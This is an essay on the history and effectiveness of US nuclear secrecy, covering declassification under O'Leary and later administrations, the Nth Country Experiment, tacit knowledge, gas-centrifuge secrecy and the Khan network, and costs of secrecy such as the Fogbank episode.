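On 7 December 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, announced an Openness Initiative. The National Academies quoted her department as saying it was intended "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy". *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that she disclosed 204 secret underground nuclear tests, 36 of which had accidentally released radioactive particles into the air, and 33.5 metric tons of plutonium in government stores. She also released research on fusion energy. O'Leary explained in *Openness* (1993) that the government had kept about a fifth of its tests secret so that the Russians would not monitor them.

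O'Leary's second announcement, on 27 June 1994, covered 119 declassification decisions. The Department released the quantities and locations of its highly enriched uranium, more data on tests, information on radiation experiments on people, and the size of the nuclear stockpile up to 1961. *Declassified Stockpile Data 1945 to 1994* suggested that American negotiators could use the figures to seek similar information from other nuclear powers. The Department also released details of a 1962 test that used plutonium of the grade power reactors produce and yielded less than 20 kilotons. *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* explained that this release was meant to make the public more aware of proliferation.

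O'Leary made further announcements on 6 February 1996 and 15 January 1997. The first included an account of American plutonium production since 1944. During this period the Department was finishing a review of what still needed to be secret. It had published a draft of the review for comment on 1 February 1996, and the final version has the same date as her last announcement.

About 50 people took part in the review, which covered thousands of topics in some 850 guides. They concluded that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country from getting its first nuclear weapon, though it could make more advanced weapons much slower and costlier to develop. They wanted "higher fences" around 137 topics and less secrecy elsewhere. They also asked Congress to stop treating nuclear information as born secret and to let the Secretary choose what to restrict, which Congress has not done.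 Quist is sceptical of the process because each working group met for only four to six days to revise drafts that the classification office had written. He also thinks the Department released some topics without enough study.

Among the harsher critics, a *Washington Times* columnist called the first announcement, made on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, the most devastating attack on the foundations of American security since that bombing. Brookings' *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data* answered critics by listing what had been released and noting that the Defense Department had approved it. The list consists largely of totals, such as 1,030 tests and 47,810 retired weapons, which nobody could use to design a bomb. The security objection is stronger for the fusion releases, because laser fusion shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb.

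Steven Aftergood, who followed the initiative closely as a campaigner against secrecy, considers it the sharpest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. In Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), he credits O'Leary personally and concludes that choosing the right head of an agency matters more than rewriting its policy. He also observes that environmentalists asked about pollution and arms controllers about stockpiles, while much of the technical data interested nobody.

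He agrees with Wellerstein that the lasting effect was limited. O'Leary's successors could not take back what she had released, but most of them behaved more like her predecessors. For example, the Department began publishing a regular list in 1994 of everything it had declassified since 1946. But it marked the last edition, from 2002, "for official use only" and did not release it until 2009, after a freedom of information request from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

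### Congress orders a second check

In 1995 Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable records once they were 25 years old. His order did not apply to Restricted Data, but secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act were also in ordinary defence and diplomatic files, sometimes unmarked. To meet the deadline, agencies released whole series of files after reading only a sample. Three senators complained in 1998 of a "frenzied attempt" to finish on time. That October, Congress required a page-by-page search for nuclear secrets unless a file was highly unlikely to contain any.

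The Department then checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released and found nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them, or 1.6%. Later audits covered about 184 million publicly available pages at the National Archives and found 654 documents released by mistake. The two results are hard to compare, since one counts pages and the other documents, but the second suggests that such mistakes were rare in the archives as a whole. The new rule required a lot of labor. At a page a minute, reviewing 184 million pages would take about 1,500 people a working year. Congress accepted delays in releasing many harmless historical records to prevent a small number of irreversible releases.

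### Counting the warheads

The size of a nuclear stockpile changes over time, unlike a fact of nature, so a government can stop publishing new totals even though it cannot withdraw old ones. Until 2010, the United States had published totals only up to 1961. DVIDS's *U.S. Declassifies Nuclear Stockpile Details to Promote Transparency* (2010) reports that the Obama administration released the rest in May 2010, including the peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, and said that transparency would help stem proliferation.

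| Warheads in the US stockpile | At the end of September | Administration that released the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,113 | 2009 | Obama |
| 4,571 | 2015 | Obama |
| 3,822 | 2017 | Trump |
| 3,750 | 2020 | Biden |
| 3,748 | 2023 | Biden |

The 2015 stockpile figure embarrassed the government that published it, because it showed that Obama had reduced the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War. FAS's *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* notes this and welcomes the release because it let the public hold him to his own aims. In 2019 the Trump administration stopped disclosing the total. The Biden administration resumed disclosure in 2021, then refused for three years before releasing the missing figures in 2024.

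The refusals hid little. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, recounts that just before the 2024 release, researchers at FAS had estimated 3,708 warheads, which was 40, or about 1%, too low. But they had reliable earlier disclosures to start from, and the stockpile had barely changed. A rapid build-up would quickly make the old figures a poor guide.

As of February 2026, the latest figure was still the one for September 2023. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired that month, though the two countries had stopped exchanging public data on deployed weapons in 2023. Britain had announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish figures for its operational stockpile. On 2 March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that France would no longer disclose its size either, according to Flatoff (2026),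 *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*.

People outside the US government can still get some information by asking for it. In August 2026, after a records request, the government released withheld sections of a study of how plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, change with age. Opponents of two new pit factories, which could cost more than $30 billion, had expected the study to support their case. Fretwell (2026) reports in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that the study's scientists found the pits beginning to age but still adequate for weapons, yet recommended going ahead with plans to make new ones.

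## Did secrecy keep others from designing a bomb?

The officials who reviewed nuclear secrecy in the 1990s thought it could only delay a country's first bomb. Nobody can observe when a country would have got the bomb if all the information had been open, so any figure for the delay is partly a guess.

### What counts as a delay

Secrecy can slow one task without delaying the bomb. Suppose a country needs six years to produce its fissile material, and its physicists need one year to design a weapon with open information or three years without it. Secrecy about design then causes no delay, because the slower design is still ready three years before the material. But if the country buys stolen material in the first year, the same secrecy delays its bomb by two years.

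There are too few real programmes for a comparison to settle the matter. By the mid-1990s, only nine countries had exploded a nuclear weapon or were widely thought to have been able to, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They differed in money, uranium, engineers, allies and how badly their leaders wanted a bomb, and any of these differences could explain a slow programme. The comparison also leaves out governments that never started, and secrecy may have discouraged some of them by making the task look harder.

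### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from public information alone. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about an unspecified "Nth country" that might come next.

The three participants had all received their doctorates that year. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. In *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the laboratory's account edited by Frank (1967), Selden recalls knowing "absolutely nothing about explosives" except that TNT was one.

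The three participants could read anything unclassified. The laboratory did calculations for them and acted as the support staff that a real country would have, using only techniques from the open literature. The three had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give away an answer by facial expression. The committee answered only what they asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares this to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The three also needed security clearances, because whatever they worked out would be born secret.

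The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but the final design and report took two and a half years. Much of the work was part-time, and the total effort was about three person-years. In the first account, the designers estimated that the final report took about half a person-year, but according to the second, documentation took almost half of the total effort. The design itself therefore took somewhere between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

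On 10 April 1967 the laboratory told the three designers to assume it had tested their bomb, and gave them a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Nobody had built or exploded anything. Two Livermore physicists had checked the design using computer programs that the designers had not been allowed to use. The physicists disagreed with some of the team's figures and thought its confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was unwarranted. The laboratory still judged the experiment a success. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that collects declassified records, Dobson said decades later that Frank had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

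The government released part of the 1967 report in 1995, at the National Security Archive's request, but withheld the list of unclassified publications that the designers had used. Withholding the list is consistent with government lawyers' argument against *The Progressive* that a good selection of public facts can itself be worth protecting.

The experiment left out most of the work of getting a bomb. The designers did not have to produce plutonium, build the weapon or test it, and under the rules they were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. According to estimates in an appendix, the plants to produce the plutonium would cost a country about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

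Even as a test of design, the experiment was easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had nearly twenty years of published research that the wartime scientists had lacked. But they could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues. They also chose the harder of the two known types of fission bomb, partly because it appealed to them more, and thought they could have finished the simpler one much sooner.

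The experiment could not measure the delay directly, because no second team had access to the secrets, but it suggests an upper limit. If three good physicists could produce a credible design in two and a half years, secrecy about design could not have delayed a similar team by more than that, and it would probably have delayed a full-time team much less. This limit applies only to the 1960s. In 1946 there was far less to read, although the Pennsylvania physicists whose story Wellerstein tells had already arrived at the idea of implosion.

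### A student's term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, took an arms control seminar taught by Freeman Dyson and Harold Feiveson and wrote a paper for it on designing an atomic bomb. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips found almost everything he needed in public sources, guessed one part, and got an A. He hoped to persuade the government to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson quote his reasoning in *AI "Born Secret"?*: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could."

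People at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb in Phillips's term paper would work. Lange takes the paper as proof that there were no nuclear secrets left, but it is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, because a good grade in a seminar doesn't show that a design would work. Weapons physicists had found fault with the figures of three PhDs who had spent years on their design, so a term paper probably contained worse mistakes. Phillips called himself a below-average student, but he was still studying physics at Princeton, and his success would be little evidence of what "almost any intelligent person" could do.

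Zhang and Henderson say the government classified the paper. Lange adds that French and Pakistani callers asked Phillips for a copy and that he refused. In Time's version, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. The French request is weak evidence of the paper's usefulness, since France had tested its first bomb sixteen years earlier.

If a student's bomb had even a fair chance of exploding, governments had good reason to lock up plutonium. Phillips could make that point without a reliable design, and it doesn't depend on whether any secrets were left.

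### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that making a fission bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as the basic design, which they accept is no longer secret. Tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. They think the world could therefore partly uninvent nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing and making them for perhaps two generations, much of this skill might vanish, and anyone who then wanted a bomb would have the textbooks but would have to repeat something like the original invention.

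Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. That autumn Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie attributes much of this growth to practical tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple, though the laboratory had also taken on purifying plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment fits this history, because Oppenheimer was not far wrong about the number of theorists and most of the other staff did work that the experiment left out.

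The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, reports that designers insisted computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis writes that the laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

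Designers may have overstated how much depended on them, since a permanent test ban was likely and their jobs were at risk. They were also experts in refined modern weapons, whereas a country's first bomb can be big and inefficient. Still, Dennis notes that designers were often happy when a test came within 25% of their prediction, so even the best programs evidently required a good deal of judgement.

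The third body of evidence comes from programmes that struggled despite a great deal of help. Dennis discusses several of the same cases and adds Livermore and Pakistan.

| Programme | What its builders had | What happened | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, early 1950s | All of Los Alamos's classified information | The first two tests failed | The designers deliberately tried new materials and methods |
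| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb | Took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project | It had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war |
| Britain, to 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Took longer than the Manhattan Project | It changed the design and had to make its own plutonium |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Reportedly, Chinese blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs | The gift apparently did little to speed up its work | The reports may be wrong, and nobody knows how fast it would have gone otherwise |
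| Iraq, to 1991 | Key equipment bought abroad | Had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War | It had not produced enough material for one |

Livermore is the best evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because its staff had the same government, money and secrets as Los Alamos, but they made their work harder by avoiding proven designs. The Soviet and Iraqi cases are weaker, since both countries were short of fissile material. The details of the Soviet work are better evidence. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) quote in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, points out that Soviet washers, solder and glues differed from American ones. Soviet engineers therefore had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details.

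If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, classified documents are less valuable than officials have assumed. The Livermore, Soviet, British and Pakistani teams all had access to important secrets and still had to spend time learning for themselves how to build a weapon. They would have needed much of that time even if the United States had published everything, so secrecy did not cause that part of the delay.

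### How far the bomb can be uninvented

MacKenzie concedes that the argument has limits. Past programmes show newcomers how hard the task is, and engineers can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons. He also can't rule out a simpler route to a crude bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that somebody willing to take short cuts might build such a bomb reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Dennis concludes, more moderately, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably wouldn't stop a programme but would mean more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait.

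MacKenzie also thought that countries might lose much of their skill by accident if they stopped testing. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its laboratories have trained a new generation of weapons scientists using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*. The laboratories' senior managers still say that the reliability of the stockpile depends on expert judgement. This record is evidence against an accidental loss of skill while the laboratories stay open, but it is little guide to what would happen if they closed for fifty years.

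Closing them would mean much more than letting people forget. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions. That seems right, because a government that kept its plutonium and engineers could relearn the rest much faster than one starting from nothing.

### Which secrets were worth keeping

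In November 1945 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep secret "the practical production methods", which they had developed at enormous expense. He said that sharing these would involve more than scientists or diplomats sending over formulas (Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*). The later evidence mostly supports him. Production was usually the slowest part of a programme, so keeping its methods secret could delay a rival's bomb, and the rival could rediscover them only by building expensive plants. Secrecy about the general principles of a fission bomb was much less useful, because three newcomers could reconstruct them from a library.

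Test results, and the computer programs that designers checked against them, were also worth protecting. Livermore's reviewers could find weaknesses in the Nth Country design partly because they had such programs. The project's three designers thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Without American test data, a country could learn what the data showed only by testing its own bombs.

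Classification matters less for tacit knowledge, so a government that wants to contain it has to care where its experienced designers and engineers take jobs.

The value of keeping detailed bomb designs secret is harder to judge. Keeping them from a government that must spend years making plutonium may gain nothing, but design and manufacture are the main obstacles left for a group that has bought or stolen the material. Selden thought that terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The National Security Archive, which has appealed against some of the cuts in the Livermore reports, also regards fissile material as the most significant barrier. Still, it finds it hard to fault the government for giving design information special protection.

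## How long did secrecy hold back uranium enrichment?

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Secrecy about enrichment should therefore have mattered more than secrecy about design. At first, the size of the task was itself a barrier. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), says the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI wrote in 1983 that experts had long assumed only wealthy industrial countries could afford such plants.

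The gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning a gas very fast, lowered that barrier. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of enrichment then had to rely much more on secrecy.

### An American mistake and a Soviet machine

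The idea of separating isotopes with a centrifuge was never secret. Lindemann, to whom Szilard later took his plan for sharing results privately, proposed it in 1919 with another British scientist, Francis Aston. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, who later sat on Breit's committee, was the first to do it, separating chlorine isotopes in 1934.

In 1941 American officials gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, but Beams could not make his machines run reliably, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, observes that the project tried many methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory, so nobody else could correct that laboratory's mistakes. He also reports Kemp's finding that the engineering that eventually fixed the centrifuge predated the Manhattan Project, with most of it dating from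 around 1900. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, writes that the United States had led in centrifuge design and abandoned a technology that was still immature. The Americans therefore went without a good centrifuge for more than a decade because they had wrongly concluded that it was a dead end, not because of foreign secrecy.

The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian specialists, including Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, to work on the gas centrifuge, and by the mid-1950s they had a simple design that ran reliably. American intelligence had little reason to expect this, since a returned prisoner told the CIA in 1955 that one of the Germans doubted the centrifuge would ever work on an industrial scale, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The Soviet Union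 later built an enrichment industry around centrifuges, and Bukharin (2004) calls that industry the crown jewel of Russia's nuclear complex in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*.

The Soviet government released Zippe in 1956, and early the next year he gave the AEC a full briefing in Washington. Soviet secrecy about the new design had lasted only a few years, because the men who knew it went home. Zippe wanted to sell centrifuges. He began working with the German company Degussa and patented his design, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

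In 1958 the AEC hired Zippe to repeat his Soviet centrifuge work at the University of Virginia. The project and his progress reports were unclassified. AEC policy at the time allowed officials to classify centrifuge information only when the technology "could reasonably be used" to produce uranium-235 in large quantities. Under such a rule, officials start protecting a method after it has shown promise, when the early reports are already circulating.

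The AEC then paid Union Carbide to find out how dangerous the machine was. Kemp found that a team of no more than 15 people mastered it and had a group of linked centrifuges working within 15 months. The team had Zippe's results and American industry to draw on, so a poorer country could not count on working as fast.

### The agreement of 1960

The United States had already tried once to keep centrifuges from another country. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes Brazil's attempt in 1954 to buy three from a West German firm. Wilhelm Groth, one of the two Hamburg scientists who had alerted the German army to fission in 1939, was helping the Brazilians. The Allied authorities still occupying West Germany refused permission at Washington's request. Brazil got the machines a few years later, once the Germans could decide for themselves. By 1960 a State Department expert considered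 them slightly obsolete.

In February 1960 the AEC told other agencies that 20 countries were capable of building a centrifuge plant for weapons material. The AEC could classify American research, but that would achieve little while the Germans and Dutch worked openly. The Germans could not legally classify their own research if the equivalent British or Dutch research was unclassified. Szilard had faced the same difficulty as the AEC in 1939, when keeping research secret in New York was no use unless researchers in Paris did the same.

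The Americans expected West Germany to refuse, because it had promised not to have nuclear weapons and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that German companies might suspect the Americans of protecting their monopoly on reactor fuel and tell both governments "to go to hell". But when American officials visited in July, the Germans and Dutch were receptive. The British had already classified their work. West Germany announced in October that it would do the same, and the Dutch followed early in 1961, which completed what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement.

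This pact succeeded where Szilard's had failed, most likely because only four governments had to agree and they did not need each scientist's consent. The German government went ahead even though Groth had told the AEC in September 1960 that state secrecy came a bit late and would discourage research and investment. He allowed that it might be of marginal use against the spread of weapons.

The negotiations publicized the centrifuge. A trade newsletter, *Nucleonics Week*, learned of the confidential talks in August, and on 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran the story on their front pages. One headline read "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control". This was close to what Bostrom later called an attention hazard. Anyone could already read the technical literature, but the articles showed every government that American officials considered this method dangerous.

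At a closed hearing on 30 August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians already had it. Charles Sullivan of the State Department replied that the aim was to classify "any further developments". AEC chairman John McCone admitted that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". He also joked that the technology might be within the capacity of Chicago gangsters. But the AEC's director of classification told the senators that Brazil did not know how to copy the machines it had bought.

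British experts thought the open literature was already enough to build inefficient centrifuges that could make weapons material. The leader of the Dutch programme, Jacob Kistemaker, thought the unpublished know-how might be the key to restricting the technology. Both may have been partly right, since the agreement could protect know-how and later improvements but came too late to keep the basic machine secret.

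### What officials thought secrecy was worth

In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to develop a small secret plant that could make enough uranium-235 for a weapon. It gave separate figures for countries with and without knowledge of American work, so the difference between the figures is an official estimate of how long secrecy would delay a country.

| Kind of country | Without knowledge of US work | With it |
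|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden or Japan | 8 years | 5 years |
| Partly industrial, such as India or Brazil | About 9 years, with some imports | About 7 years, with some imports |
| Little industry, such as Egypt or Pakistan | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, secrecy delayed a highly industrial country by three years and a partly industrial one by two. The estimates were rough, and four years earlier the same company had estimated that highly industrial countries would need only five years in total. Still, the figures suggest that the AEC's own contractor expected modest delays, except in the poorest countries.

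The United States kept its centrifuge improvements within a small group. By the end of 1966, only about 500 or 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. Even so, an AEC task force conceded around January 1967 that a country might make significant progress using unclassified information.

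Governments then loosened the rules for commercial reasons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed a joint enrichment company, Urenco, and in 1972 they asked for less secrecy so that it could sell its technology. Quist reports that in 1974 they moved some information into a category with easier clearance requirements. The United States did something similar in 1978 to make a planned centrifuge plant in Ohio cheaper to build. Neither change made the information public.

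### Countries that built their own

In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied its centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. This is the best-known story of how enrichment spread, and it suggests that secrecy worked for about 15 years after the 1960 agreement, until a spy stole the designs.

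Kemp thinks the story is misleading. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could deny them. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technology was a real barrier at first, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing caught up.

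Reports of Kemp's count differ slightly. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The two figures may measure different things, but either way about two-thirds of the programmes support his view.

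The opposing view is that the programmes of greatest concern to governments depended on foreign supplies. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Burr likewise notes that Pakistan had stolen designs but also needed equipment from secret purchasing networks.

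The two sides are largely describing different countries. Kemp's independent builders include Sweden and Italy, and Sweden's success is weak evidence of what Libya could do. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not organize the necessary research. But a country that buys parts may be taking an easier route, so its purchases do not prove that buying was its only option.

Iraq comes closest to a test of the claim that almost anyone can succeed alone. It began a centrifuge programme in 1987 with Beams's old unclassified design, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running the machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It then turned to German engineers, who helped it build and test a version of an early Urenco machine by January 1991. Iraq's experience counts against the claim, but it had started from the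 design that the Manhattan Project had failed to make work, and it looked for help within about a year.

Stolen designs did not always save time either. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries developing their own simpler ones took two years on average. These figures measure the time to a working design, not to a plant or a bomb, so they do not contradict Union Carbide's longer estimates. Pakistan gave up a simpler machine to pursue the design that Khan stole, which Urenco had already abandoned. His plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices.

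Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 and did not test a complete group of linked centrifuges until April 2006, 19 years later, though it had suspended the work for part of that time. Khan's customers used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies recognize what they were buying. Montgomery's conclusion that the spread of these centrifuges was on balance a success for nonproliferation seems too generous, since Pakistan used the stolen design to make the material for its first bomb. He is more convincing on Libya and Iran, which had the secret information and still made slow progress. Shortages of skill and reliable parts held them back, and export controls could worsen those shortages, but secrecy could not have caused them.

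### An old method and a new one

In the 1980s Iraq's main hope for bomb material was the electromagnetic method, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. The Smyth Report had revealed in 1945 that the method worked, and the United States had since declassified much of the wartime research. In 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist had dismissed the danger that another country would use it, judging the method too inefficient and labour-intensive for anyone to take seriously.

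He was judging it as an American with better methods available. An inefficient method might look attractive to a government that could not easily buy centrifuges, if documents describing the method were published. The Department of Energy's 1997 review of secrecy adopted the principle that information obsolete by American standards may still deserve classification because it could help others. But even with the published research, Iraq did not build a bomb before the 1991 war.

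Even people with access to the secrets struggled with laser enrichment. Under a 1967 policy review, any new separation method with a reasonable prospect of practical production stayed secret, and the AEC revised its specific rules for lasers in 1974. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States Enrichment Corporation, a private company the government had created, abandoned the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending. In 2003 the company also gave up Silex, the partly classified Australian process, because it would cost too much to commercialize.

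Secrecy cannot explain why the insiders failed, so engineering and cost are more likely reasons. Secrecy may still have kept out researchers who could have helped. And a method too expensive for producing commercial reactor fuel might be affordable for a government that wants only a few bombs.

### How much of the delay was secrecy?

| Method | First developed | Classified or released | When others had it |
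|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | US, Second World War | Smyth gave an outline in 1945; details stayed secret, and most moved from Secret to Confidential in 1989 | China completed a plant in 1963 |
| Electromagnetic | US, Second World War | Smyth gave an outline in 1945; the US later released much of the detail | Iraq was using it in the 1980s |
| Gas centrifuge | First separation in 1934; reliable Soviet machine by the mid-1950s | Open reports in 1958–60; four governments classified new work in 1960–61; partial relaxations in 1974 and 1978 | Pakistan had stolen designs by the mid-1970s; at least 20 countries had built or acquired the technology by 2012 |
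| Laser | US programme from about 1972 | Revised secrecy rules in 1974; parts of Silex classified in 2001 | The US company had abandoned both its own method and Silex by 2003 |

The gap between a method's invention and its use elsewhere is a poor measure of what secrecy achieved, because it includes years when nobody was trying to use the method. Iraq took up the electromagnetic method about forty years after Smyth described it. The diffusion method reached China while its details were still secret. In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification wrote that China would not have the technology for many years, but the Chinese had already started building their plant.

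The dates are more informative for the centrifuge. Zippe's reports were public by 1960, but according to Kemp, the technical barrier lasted until the 1970s and 1980s. For those ten or twenty years, many countries could have had the basic design and still lacked the tools or skill to use it. Better secrecy in Virginia might have lengthened the delay, but Zippe had learned the design in the Soviet Union and was already working with a German company before the AEC hired him.

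## What did nuclear secrecy cost science, safety and democratic control?

Secrecy may have kept enrichment from other countries for some years, but it also kept useful information from American scientists. Groves admitted this in February 1946, when he told a Senate committee that a scientist works better the more he knows about his own and related fields, but that in atomic research "the military security overrides that". Quist quotes him in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* (2002), a chapter on the drawbacks of classification for the government that uses it. Secrecy also harmed people outside the laboratories, including farmers who lived near plutonium plants.

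### Repeated work and missing criticism

Classification is meant partly to make rivals spend time and money repeating work. It also makes friendly researchers without a clearance repeat work when they could be studying new problems. Examples are hard to find because someone who repeats a secret experiment usually doesn't know it. Quist offers indirect evidence from a 1970 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board credited a 1946 decision to release wartime research on microwave electronics and computers with significantly increasing the American lead in both fields. American industry was well placed to lead in them anyway, so the decision may deserve only part of the credit.

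Secret work also gets less criticism. A published paper can reach every expert in the world, while a classified report may reach only a few people, none of whom knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake. Quist's clearest example is from 1912 and 1913, when the British navy secretly compared systems for aiming its guns and chose an inferior one, which hurt it badly at the Battle of Jutland. In nuclear research, Bothe's mistake about graphite and the Manhattan Project's about the centrifuge may have lasted longer because so few people could check the work.

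The Manhattan Project was very secretive, yet it succeeded quickly. Quist attributes this to the project employing most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the Allied countries, which meant the best critics were already inside. The AEC could not count on employing so many of them in peacetime. In 1949 it complained that many scientists were reluctant to join because they expected to do only classified work and publish little. A 1970 Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work were having increasing trouble recruiting the most brilliant people, though the Vietnam War had probably also made weapons work less attractive.

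Some scientists concluded that open research was the better protection. A 1946 report on wartime science held that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy". But after Soviet and American scientists met at Geneva in 1955, Wigner, who had helped Szilard in 1939, and the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote that the Americans would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and hid its own discoveries. The strength of this objection depends on which side can use a result faster. In 1955 the United States had more laboratories and factories than the Soviet Union, so it could safely share more than a weaker country could.

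### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Secrecy can also leave a government dependent on a few people's memories. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, began a programme to renew the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. The programme needed a material called Fogbank, which the agency had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility.

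The NNSA knew about these problems from the start and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot work to other warheads. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. It finished the first renewed warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending an extra $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited.

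Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an article in a Los Alamos journal that traced the trouble to an impurity that the old process had left in the material and the new one removed.

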